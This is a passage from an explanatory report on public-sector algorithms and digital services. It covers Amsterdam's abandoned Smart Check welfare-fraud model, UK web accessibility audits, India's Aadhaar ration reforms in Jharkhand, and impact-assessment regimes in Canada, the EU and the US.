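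The city also says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which contradicts the journalists. The journalists' version is more convincing, because they describe their tests in detail and say the results largely match the city's unpublished internal reports. But European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned totals. The original division between training and test data could not be reproduced, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from the city's bias report by more than rounding would explain. The totals also cover only one characteristic at a time, such as gender or citizenship, so nobody can use them to check de Zwart's concern about migrant women.

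In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. Members of the team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

### An objection that a bias test could not answer

Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission had all approved Smart Check, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, had not. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. In March 2022, two months before the developers ran their first bias test, the council advised them to stop.

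It objected to variables such as year of birth, and to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. Its broadest objection was that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Better tuning could not meet this objection, because a model with equal error rates would still score the other 97%.

The council got the developers to remove age and reduce the number of variables, but it could not change the decision to go ahead. De Koning doubted that its members would ever have supported the project, and told reporters there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. The city gave a more substantial reply in its Algorithm Register entry, arguing that the model made checks more proportionate because it would choose whom to investigate better than caseworkers, so fewer people would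 be investigated needlessly.

The city compared Smart Check with the existing screening, in which a caseworker already reads every application, while the council asked whether the intrusion was justified at all. Some council members considered the existing process discriminatory too. The city's argument would be sound if the model chose better, but in the pilot it did not. The council's argument still needs to show that an algorithm reading an application is a greater intrusion than a caseworker reading it. Elected politicians did not get to consider either question in time. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, said that she and her colleagues heard about the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

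De Koning's remark about emotion reflects the common assumption that officials can judge what is good for claimants without their agreement. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain to test how well people who don't receive benefits understand those who do. In the first survey, 987 Americans imagined a benefits decision that would take a public servant eight weeks. An AI program could make it one to six weeks sooner but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more people. Participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

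On average, people accepted a wrongful rejection rate about 2.4 percentage points higher for each week saved. Benefit claimants were 5.9 points less willing on the scale to use the AI than other participants, who overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points when asked to guess their answers. In Britain, where about half of the 1,462 participants received the benefit in question, the overestimate was 4.2 points even though participants earned a bonus for accurate guesses. Claimants' guesses about everyone else were close to correct. People who had claimed benefits in the past or knew a claimant did not guess measurably better. In a third survey, of 800 Americans choosing between pairs of AI programs, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as other people did.

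The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) presents these results alongside the story of Smart Check, but they apply to it only indirectly. Participants answered hypothetical questions about wrongful rejections, whereas Amsterdam's applicants faced wrongful investigations. The difference of six points out of 100 is also modest. Still, the surveys give officials a good reason to ask claimants rather than rely on their own sympathy for them. They also suggest that promising an appeal will not win claimants over, since telling British participants that they could appeal to a human made no statistically significant difference to their preferences.

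### Whether the principles failed or worked

De Zwart thinks the case shows the limits of responsible AI practices such as bias tests and impact assessments. In his view, the city used every tool available and still went ahead with something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* similarly describes a system that failed despite years of effort. On another reading, the principles worked. Amsterdam said in advance what would count as unfair, measured it in live use, and stopped within months when it could not show the system was fair. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

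The second reading describes the bias tests more accurately. The tests revealed a serious problem before launch and another in the pilot, and an official with the power to end the project acted on them. But the pilot put real people through more investigations than the old process would have, and the city had received advice to stop about 20 months earlier. The tests could show whether Smart Check distributed mistakes evenly, and the city treated a good result as a reason to proceed. No step required anyone to decide whether the city should profile applicants at all. Beard and Longstaff's principle of "ought before can" would have put that question first. De Zwart suggested using the same technology to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

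Stopping the project also did not make the process fair. Applications went back to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, found this the difficult part of the decision. Groot Wassink ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, but the caseworkers could not have met that condition either. A new system should arguably meet a higher standard than an old one, because a single model repeats the same mistake on every application and the body introducing it should carry the burden of proof. Even so, the old system's bias still needs to be corrected.

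The city council endorsed his decision in April 2024, and the Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. Bodaar said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The Participation Council no longer exists, but the City of Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) requires clients or their organisations to hold at least six seats on the city's welfare advisory council, which has up to twelve.

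Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that risk profiling harms the presumption of innocence and leaves people powerless to challenge the profiling. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's system that used five years of real decisions, found that independent evaluations of deployed systems were still comparatively rare. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

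## Including the people least able to use a system

Amsterdam's bias tests counted mistakes among people who had applied for welfare, so they left out anyone who gave up on the form or never found it. Under Beard and Longstaff's accessibility principle, designers must not dismiss these people as "edge cases". Governments have tried to meet this demand by setting technical standards so that more people can use digital services, and by providing another way to access them for people who still can't.

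### Turning accessibility into a test

Most legal duties on public websites rest on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body. The guidelines consist of "success criteria" at three levels, A, AA and AAA, and public bodies usually have to meet the first two. Some criteria are precise enough for a machine to check. Ordinary text, for example, needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 against its background. The tester takes the luminance of the lighter colour (L<sub>1</sub>) and the darker one (L<sub>2</sub>), each on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and calculates:

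(L<sub>1</sub> + 0.05) / (L<sub>2</sub> + 0.05)

Black on white scores 21. A mid-grey on white that looks fine to a young designer may score 4.4 and fail.

The European standard EN 301 549 combines the web criteria with requirements for other technology. It began in 2014 as a standard for public purchasing, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. A 2016 EU directive requires member states to ensure that public bodies' websites and apps are accessible, and Britain has had similar regulations since 2018. A British public body must also publish a statement that lists its site's known faults and names a contact. It can claim an exemption if a repair would be a disproportionate burden, but not because it lacks time or knowledge.

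Full compliance with accessibility rules is rare, even among the institutions that make them. The European Commission's *Accessibility statement*, last reviewed in July 2026, describes its main website as "partially compliant".

### What British auditors found

The Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024) gives unusually full figures for the UK from January 2022 to September 2024. Most sites got a simplified test, in which auditors ran an automated checker on a few pages, tried to navigate them using only a keyboard, and enlarged them to 400%. Others got a detailed test against every criterion at levels A and AA, using tools such as screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. The auditors then sent each organisation a report of the faults, normally gave it 12 weeks to fix them, and retested them.

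| | Simplified tests | Detailed tests | Mobile apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 1,151 | 52 | 21 |
| Free of problems at first test | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Problems found | 26,171 | 2,736 | 880 |
| Problems fixed | 13,882 (53%) | 1,857 (68%) | 743 (84%) |
| Cases referred for possible enforcement | 276 | 26 | 8 |

Public bodies fixed 55% of all the problems. The Government Digital Service reports that 12.4% were still unfixed at the retest, but this seems to count only the simplified tests. Including the other two kinds of test raises the figure to about 16%. Auditors did not retest the remaining 29%, because the page or site was gone or the organisation had not replied.

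Organisations were given a report and a deadline, but after 12 weeks only about a third of the sites in completed simplified cases had an acceptable result, meaning that the organisation had fixed the faults or had a short-term plan to do so. After further correspondence, the share rose to 70%. The comparable figure for 2020–2021 was 59%, although the Central Digital and Data Office's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps 2020-2021* concentrated on larger organisations, which generally find repairs easier. The Government Digital Service attributes part of the improvement to the extra time its auditors spent writing to people.

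The threat of enforcement also helped. Britain's equality regulator wrote to 93 public bodies in England and Wales that had not done enough, and 66 complied without formal action. In Northern Ireland, by contrast, a disabled person has to sue in a county court, usually within six months. Auditors would have had few cases to examine if they had waited for complaints, since the national advice service referred only 12 to them in nearly three years.

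There was no comparison group of organisations without a report, so some of the repairs might have happened anyway. But public bodies are unlikely to have fixed more than 16,000 listed faults by coincidence. This is much better evidence that designs changed than exists for most ethical principles, and getting it probably depends on having both a standard that defines a fault and an official who checks again.

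It is less certain whether the changes last. Auditors compared two simplified tests of the same 47 sites, done some time apart. The average number of problems per page fell from 3.3 to 2.0, though changes in the auditors' methods make the figures hard to compare. At the end of each round, 23 of the 47 organisations had done enough to avoid a referral. Between rounds, six improved and six slipped back. The Government Digital Service has seen knowledge of accessibility disappear when staff leave.

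### What the tests miss

Automated checkers find only about 30–40% of accessibility problems, according to the Government Digital Service. A program can detect that an image has no text description, but it can't reliably tell whether a description is useful. The British simplified test includes manual checks but does not examine whether a form explains a user's mistakes, so a housing form that rejects an applicant's income with the words "invalid entry" could pass. A form full of legal jargon could pass even a detailed test, because WCAG's criterion on reading level is at level AAA, which the law does not require.

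Figures from different countries are hard to compare for similar reasons. Austria's simplified checks are purely automated, according to digitalbarrierefrei.at, which publishes the country's results. In Luxembourg, the Information and Press Service's *2025* (2026) reports that four of 16 fully audited sites scored below 50%, and the service does not consider sites below that level accessible.

Ireland's latest results are mixed. In the National Disability Authority's *Ireland’s Annual Monitoring Report 2025*, the average score in simplified reviews rose from 46% to 55%, and errors per page fell from 14 to 11. But the share of pages with no errors also fell, from 59% to 48%. The worst pages may have improved while more of the good ones developed errors. Someone applying for a benefit has to get through every page, so one broken button can matter more than the average score.

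American agencies often fail to look for accessibility faults before launch. *Federal Accessibility*, published in November 2026 by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that most agencies responding to a 2025 survey tested inconsistently. GAO staff also posed as members of the public and reported faults on the websites of 23 agencies, and 14 of the agencies fixed them. Faults are also common outside government. *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (McSaveney, 2026) reports that automated checks in February 2026 found at least one failure on 95.9% of the world's top million home pages, up from 94.8% a year earlier and the first rise since 2020.

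All these figures describe websites. None of them tells a government how many disabled people obtained a service they would otherwise have missed.

### People who need another way in

A perfectly accessible website is no use to someone without a phone, and some people who have one can't manage passwords. The charity Age UK warns in *Digital Done Right* (2026) that British organisations are gradually withdrawing their offline alternatives and often publicise the remaining ones poorly, with some advertising them only online. It also points out that people can lose the ability to use a device as their memory or dexterity declines, so the need for offline services will not disappear with the generation that grew up without the internet.

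The problem also affects people of working age. The Good Things Foundation's *Three-quarters of adults facing digital barriers are of working age*, from October 2026, counts more than 2.2 million British adults who depend on others to go online for them. The foundation was campaigning for government money, and its broadest measure, which has 62% of adults facing digital barriers, clearly includes many who can fill in a form, so the 2.2 million figure is more useful to a housing office.

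Informal help also has risks. A woman whose husband handles her online account cannot easily tell the office that she is leaving him. An office can instead offer assisted use, in which a caseworker completes the form by phone or at a counter without needing the applicant's password. To avoid giving these applicants a worse service, it would also have to give them the same deadlines and right of appeal as everyone else.

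### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

The best evidence on what happens when a government tightens digital requirements without a working alternative comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. India's public distribution system provides subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local ration dealers. Some of the grain never reaches its intended recipients, a loss economists call leakage. Dealers may give a customer less than her full ration, or record a fake sale and keep the grain.

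Officials hoped to reduce this with Aadhaar, India's national identity number, which is linked to a person's fingerprints, irises and photograph. Jharkhand installed electronic machines in ration shops. Households had to link an Aadhaar number to their ration card, and whoever collected the food had to scan a fingerprint.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the change with the state's cooperation. They randomised the order in which 132 sub-districts received the system and compared those that got it early with those still waiting. Their sample represented 15.1 million people.

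The fingerprint checks alone did not reduce leakage. They increased exclusion by 2.4%, mostly among households that had not linked their cards, and caused more wasted trips to the shop. In a reply to critics, *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Muralidharan and his co-authors attribute the lack of savings to the government, which kept sending each dealer the full amount of grain regardless of what the machines recorded. Their critics Drèze, Khera and Somanchi add, in a piece also titled *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, that false identity was never the main problem. At most 3% of ration cards were fake, and a customer can scan her finger for 20 kilograms but receive only 18.

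### What happened when the state counted the stock

In July 2017 the state began "reconciliation", which meant reducing each dealer's next delivery by the amount of grain he should still have had. A dealer who needed 1,000 kilograms a month and whose machine showed 400 left over would receive 600. If he had sold the 400 on the side months earlier, he would have to buy grain, cheat his customers or turn some of them away.

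Jharkhand applied the rule to everything the machines had recorded, up to 11 months back. On paper, the average dealer in the early areas held about a month's supply, much of which no longer existed. Leakage accounted for 66% of the reduction in grain in the first month and 51% over four months, and the rest came out of what beneficiaries received. Drèze and colleagues cite the study's estimate that an additional 1.6 million people in the early areas, or 13% of beneficiaries there, received nothing in July. After protests from dealers and customers, the state suspended the policy within four months, then resumed it in August 2018, after the study had ended.

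Reconciliation began everywhere at once, so the randomised comparison does not measure its effects. Muralidharan and colleagues accept that they should have made this clear in their popular articles. They still have good evidence that reconciliation caused the July drop. There was no such drop for sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, and the cuts were larger where machines had been running longer. Even before reconciliation started, dealers in the early areas expected the future bribe for a ration licence to be 72% lower, presumably because they thought there would be less to steal.

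Drèze and colleagues reply that the state only recovered some past losses for a few weeks, at the expense of hungry people. They call the whole reform "pain without gain". Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that if every dealer had started from zero, leakage would still have fallen, though by less, and without significant harm to beneficiaries. This is plausible, but Jharkhand did not try that policy. The study shows that leakage fell briefly and that many people went without food, but it does not establish the long-run effect.

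### Who bore the losses

Averages can conceal this kind of harm. Suppose 1,000 households each collect 20 kilograms of grain a month. A new system stops some cheating, so 976 of them now get 20.6 kilograms, but 24 get nothing. The average rises to 20.1 kilograms, and a minister could truthfully announce an improvement. If the 24 all come from a group of 120 without linked cards, one in five of that group has lost its food. (These numbers are invented.)

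In Jharkhand, the people who lost access were not a random selection:

- **Documents:** Unlinked cards tended to belong to poorer, less educated and lower-caste households. The state cancelled many of these cards as fakes, but close to 88% of deleted cards belonged to genuine households, as The Wire reported from the economists' survey. Drèze and colleagues say that the state did not tell the families. One was that of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger.
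- **Fingerprints:** Age and manual work wear fingerprints down. Drèze and colleagues describe a widow whose scans fail but whose dealer used to give her rice anyway, since it cost him nothing. After reconciliation, every unrecorded kilogram came out of his next delivery, so the rule also removed an informal exception that had kept people fed.
- **Connectivity:** A machine that has to check fingerprints online needs a signal. However, Muralidharan and colleagues found no evidence that the effects were worse in areas with poor connections, so this explains less of the harm than one might expect.

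Altogether, the 2025 study puts the number of legitimate beneficiaries who lost access at some point at 1.5 to 2 million.

### Whether the losses were avoidable

The Indian government argues that Aadhaar gives poor people an identity document they can use anywhere, and removes duplicate and false claims that take food from everyone else. India's Supreme Court accepted this argument for welfare in 2018 but rejected compulsory linking of bank accounts. Seminar's *Seeing the poor* describes this contrast as hard to justify. Muralidharan and colleagues also see potential in the technology, for instance in letting migrant workers collect rations far from home.

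The identity check need not cause exclusion. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) reports an earlier trial of biometric smartcards for wages and pensions in Andhra Pradesh, covering 157 sub-districts and 19 million people. Leakage fell and beneficiaries' experience improved. Drèze and colleagues credit simpler technology for the better results than in Jharkhand. Muralidharan and colleagues credit the states' different aims, because Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service and let staff override failed scans generously, while Jharkhand wanted to save money and in practice offered no override. The two states differed in too many ways for the comparison to show which explanation is right, but it does undermine the idea that less corruption must mean more exclusion. Jharkhand's own earlier reforms, such as better public information about rations, also undermine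 it, since Drèze and colleagues say they reduced both.

By July 2026, 99.7% of India's ration cards had a linked Aadhaar number, according to government figures in Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked*. Officials can raise this percentage either by linking a card or by cancelling an unlinked one, so a high figure doesn't mean the document problem is solved.

India has recently both tightened and relaxed its Aadhaar requirements. *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory* (Burt, 2026) reports that households need a biometric check to buy subsidised cooking gas from October 2026. In the same month, the social justice ministry issued rules that let people receive benefits under its schemes without Aadhaar, according to Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026).

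The government also planned to disable 15.8 million "inactive" ration cards from October and give holders three months to restore them through an electronic identity check, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026). The newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) adds that the first phase covers cards unused for six months. Some of these cards are no doubt false or abandoned, but a widow whose fingerprint scans have failed since April may also look inactive, and she could fail the new electronic check too.

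A fallback can fail the same people as the original system. One Punjab district introduced iris scans at all 471 of its ration depots for older people and labourers with unreadable fingerprints. The newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026) reports that anyone who has had a lens fitted since enrolling must first update their Aadhaar record. Older people are the most likely to have had eye surgery. A paper card that shopkeepers had the authority to accept would avoid this problem, but it would allow some fraud to return.

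Muralidharan and colleagues recommend that governments keep asking beneficiaries about their experiences, for example by phoning them from call centres. A housing office could do this cheaply by calling a random sample of people who started an application last month but never finished it. It would also need to ask at food banks and shelters, because people who never started an application won't have left a phone number.

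## Impact assessments and public registers

In an impact assessment, officials describe a planned system before launch, work out whom it may hurt and how badly, and record what they will do about it. The record protects people only if it has consequences, such as a duty to bring in an outside reviewer or to switch the system off.

### How Canada scores a system

Since April 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting a new automated decision system into use. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)* (2019) covers any tool or statistical model that makes a decision about a person or produces a related assessment for an official to consider. It does not apply to systems still being tested or to several watchdogs, including the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner.

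Officials fill in an online questionnaire. Its current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Answers about risk give a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Answers about safeguards, such as consultations, audit trails and ways to challenge a decision, give a separate mitigation score of at most 77.

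Suppose a Canadian housing office assesses software that recommends whether to stop someone's payments. The table lists the real maximums alongside the office's points, which are invented for this example.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Housing office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
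| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 92 |

The office's raw score is 92 of 169 points, or 54%. Level I (little or no impact) runs up to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76%. The software is therefore at Level III, unless the office has enough safeguards to qualify for a deduction. A department whose mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum may take 15% off its raw score. The maximum mitigation score is 77, and 80% of that is 61.6, so the office needs 62 points. The deduction would lower its score to 78.2 (92 × 0.85), which is 46% of 169, and move the software to Level II.

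That one point can determine whether a person must make the final decision, as Levels III and IV require, or software may decide without direct human involvement, as Levels I and II allow. The level also determines how much outside review, notice and explanation the department must provide. Some duties apply at every level, such as consulting lawyers before development starts, monitoring results and telling people how to challenge a decision.

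Departments need a peer review for systems at Level II or higher, and one expert is enough at Levels II and III. According to guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025), reviewers can come from another government body, a university, a civil society group or a vendor. The guidance also recommends including affected groups in the consultations where possible. Under the directive, the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live.

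A low score exempts a system from most of these requirements. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that sorts employment insurance work lists a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The tool was rated Level I, so the department did not have to arrange a peer review or notify anyone. According to the assessment, staff now put active claims first and recalculate a file if the claimant asks about it. A former claimant who was underpaid may therefore have to ask before anyone reviews her file, and the department does not have to tell her that software helped set the order.

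### What a total score can hide

Adding up points makes the result predictable and prevents managers from simply declaring a system harmless. But a total can understate a serious harm. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and 8 for the type of decision, but none elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". No real system would score zero in every other area, but the example shows how much the level depends on things other than harm to people. The data questions alone are worth more points than the impact questions.

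The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no points for a protection it can't confirm. But the rule also applies to questions about risk, so a team that has never checked whether its software harms disabled people may get a lower risk score than a team that checked and found a problem.

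The housing office could also qualify for the deduction without earning any points for consultation. Consultation is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and a department needs only 62, which it can reach from the other 67. The office would still have to meet the directive's separate duties, but claimants are not among the people it must consult.

The scoring has changed over time. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions worth up to 126 points and 34 mitigation questions worth up to 46. A raw score of 40 would have been 32% (Level II) then and is 24% (Level I) now. The lower percentage does not prove that the tool has become more lenient, because the questions changed too. Anyone comparing assessments from different years still has to check which version the department used. The World Privacy Forum (2024)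 reports that the officials in charge call the assessment a work in progress.

### Judging each right separately

Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. It is a guided discussion that produces no score. A team with different kinds of expertise discusses why the organisation wants an algorithm, what data and model it will use, and how staff will use the output. In the last part, the team identifies which fundamental rights the algorithm would affect and how seriously. It then considers whether the algorithm would achieve its aim, whether a less intrusive method would be enough, and whether the benefit justifies the interference with those rights.

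Amsterdam's Participation Council raised this last question about Smart Check, and no one could answer it with a bias test. A team that takes the discussion seriously has to answer it in writing. But because there is no threshold, a team can also conclude that a severe interference is justified and proceed. The assessment does not itself trigger a stricter duty.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act makes a similar exercise compulsory. Before first using most kinds of high-risk system, a public body or a private company providing a public service must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. It must set out:

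- how, how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they face
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The organisation must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market. Software used to decide who is eligible for welfare counts as high-risk, so a housing office in the EU could well be covered. Banks that score people's credit and insurers that price life or health policies have the same duty.

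The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but legislators revised the timetable that year and it now starts on 2 December 2027, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. Until then, a housing office that launches a system can choose whether to use the method.

A note by Alessandro Mantelero for the European Commission's research ethics team shows how such an assessment could work. It is meant for researchers applying for EU funding and is dated May 2026, though he last consulted its web sources in 2024. Researchers rate the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, based on the probability and severity of harm, the number of people exposed, and the difficulty of undoing the damage. They do not turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights.

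Suppose the housing office rates its software's risk as low for privacy, low for freedom of expression and very high for equal treatment. The average would be around medium, but under Mantelero's method the office has to address the very high risk regardless of the other ratings. This method describes harm better than Canada's total does, though Canada's approach is better for deciding what the office must do, because each level comes with fixed duties. A government could combine them by letting a single "very high" rating trigger the strictest duties, whatever the total.

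Mantelero also explains why a data protection assessment, which European organisations already know well, is not enough. Although it covers risks to all of a person's rights in principle, he argues that in practice teams justify their decisions in data protection terms, which hides their reasoning about other rights. For example, an office could show that it stores nationality securely and for a limited time without discussing whether it should treat foreigners differently.

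The note is advisory and carries a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance. But its checklist instructs ethics reviewers to request an assessment if a proposal lacks one, so researchers seeking funding have a reason to comply. Most public bodies have no funder that checks for assessments in this way.

### American duties for high-impact AI

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set AI rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (3 April 2025). The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This definition applies whether or not a human oversees the decision, so a team cannot argue, as it could under Dainow and Brey's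 rules, that software that only makes recommendations needs less protection.

OMB gave agencies 365 days to document seven minimum practices for each high-impact use. Agencies must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance, train the staff who operate it, provide human oversight, offer a timely review or appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. If a use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. Canada's directive instead lets the Treasury Board decide how to respond to noncompliance.

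The American impact assessment has no score either. The agency states what the AI is for and what benefit it expects compared with its existing process, and summarises the quality of the data. It also considers how using the AI, or not using it, would affect privacy and civil rights. A reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the system looks for gaps, and a named official then signs to accept the risk. The comparison with the existing process is especially useful. In Amsterdam, it would have shown the caseworkers' bias alongside the model's.

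Agencies can legally avoid these duties in three ways. A small, short pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The same officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB. An agency can also decide that a use is not high-impact after all.

### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies were supposed to publish plans for complying with the memorandum by the end of September 2025, but FedScoop, a news site covering federal technology, could find only about 20 when it reported on them. The memorandum's practices were similar to ones the Biden administration had issued in March 2024.

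When the deadline passed on 3 April 2026, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. The answers, in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, include some of the few documented cases of assessment duties changing what a government runs:

| Agency | What it did | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or discontinued every use that fell short | Its inventory lists only one high-impact use |
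| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | Whether the four were unsafe or only undocumented |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot | No information about appeals for the other two |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short | No independent review yet of its one high-impact use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use did not meet all the requirements |
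| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses | The department did not comment |

The pauses and retirements are stronger evidence of an effect than completed forms would be, because agencies stopped running systems or sent them back for more work. The deadline probably caused most of these changes, but it is less clear that the assessments did, since an agency may retire a tool to avoid the paperwork. FedScoop's account also does not establish whether anyone was better off. Switching off a tool may have spared people harm if it was bad, or made them wait longer if it was useful.

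Relabelling is harder to judge. The Energy Department's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, and quite plausibly neither was the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. An AI use can also be labelled too low from the start. According to FedScoop, the Veterans Affairs inspector general found that leaders' wish to reduce barriers to innovation had influenced their oversight of AI chat tools. The inspectors were concerned that these leaders did not acknowledge that staff were using the tools for high-impact purposes. The memorandum contributed to this by telling agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" as well as to manage risk.

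The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had neither published an updated list nor replied. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph someone and check the face against a database. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, but it had known about the deadline for a year.

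The agriculture department also missed the deadline. Its inspector general found that the department had put adopting AI ahead of cybersecurity and governance, according to MeriTalk. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) recommends a risk assessment before any AI goes on the department's network. Such a rule would be easier to enforce than a deadline, because an unassessed system would never start running.

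### The tax agency's missing assessments

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, can demand money from people and penalise them. It uses AI in hundreds of ways and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for the tax system, reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026). Targeted News Service dates the audit to 24 September 2026, nearly six months after the deadline.

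The auditors examined how the agency had documented five AI uses. The agency had documents describing numerous testing procedures for one use, but no testing documentation for the other four (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). Managers told the auditors that staff had checked the data but had not made it a priority to record or standardise the checks. This may well be true, and five cases are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole agency. But the memorandum requires documentation as well as testing. Documentation matters because, if a taxpayer challenges an audit that software helped to select, the agency cannot use an unrecorded test to show that the software was fit for purpose.

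The agency agreed with the recommendations. It said that it had already adopted standard procedures for checking data and would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline to either finish them or stop using the AI. The agency's own rules were no weaker than OMB's, since the IRS manual provides for independent reviews of every high-impact use, but it had not fully implemented them.

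Lack of staff partly explains the gaps in impact assessments. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reported that the IRS had 126 active AI uses in its inventory as of June 2025. It also found that, after staffing cuts, the agency did not have enough skilled employees to support or develop new AI tools and had no plan for filling the gaps. People who are too busy to maintain a system are unlikely to have time to assess it.

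### What outsiders can learn from a register

Other countries have counterparts to the Dutch Algorithm Register. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a common template, with a short summary for the public and more technical detail for specialists. Canada publishes the results of its impact assessments on its Open Government Portal, including those for a veterans' mental health benefit and for the proof-of-vaccination check in the border app ArriveCAN. American agencies must list their AI uses at least once a year and post a public version of the list, although the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

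A register lets outsiders compare what an organisation tells them with what it has written down. NASA told reporters that its high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. Reporters noticed the relabelling at the Energy Department by comparing the April list with an earlier one. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check preserves the city's argument that the model would reduce needless investigations, so anyone can now compare that argument with the results of the pilot.

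Gaps in the lists limit this kind of scrutiny. Public reporting omitted 65 of the IRS's 126 AI uses because they were either too sensitive or exempt as research and development. The inventory also missed some uses altogether and did not always identify a benefit. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, published a list that did not sort uses by risk, so it did not show which ones needed an assessment.

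Even a complete register would be of little use to most claimants. A woman whose housing payments stop has no reason to search a government portal for the name of an algorithm. She needs the agency to notify her, when it sends the decision, that software was involved and how to challenge the decision. A journalist or a claimants' group can use the register to find out whether the same thing is happening to others.

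### Whether agencies can assess themselves

Critics of impact assessments object that agencies assess their own systems. In Canada, the department that wants the system answers the assessment questions, and in the United States, the reviewer works for the agency whose project is under review. Agencies often complete assessments after they have spent the money and announced the launch. Enforcement is also weak. An American agency that misses the deadline is supposed to switch off its own system, but the IRS responded to its audit by setting a new deadline.

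The American evidence supports the common argument that a written record makes later scrutiny possible. Because a rule specified what the files should contain, auditors could show that four lacked testing documents, and the IRS then promised to complete its assessments. But such scrutiny depends on somebody with access and time, such as an inspector general, and it comes after the system has been affecting people for months. The record is therefore much better for holding an agency to account than for protecting the first people affected by the system's errors.

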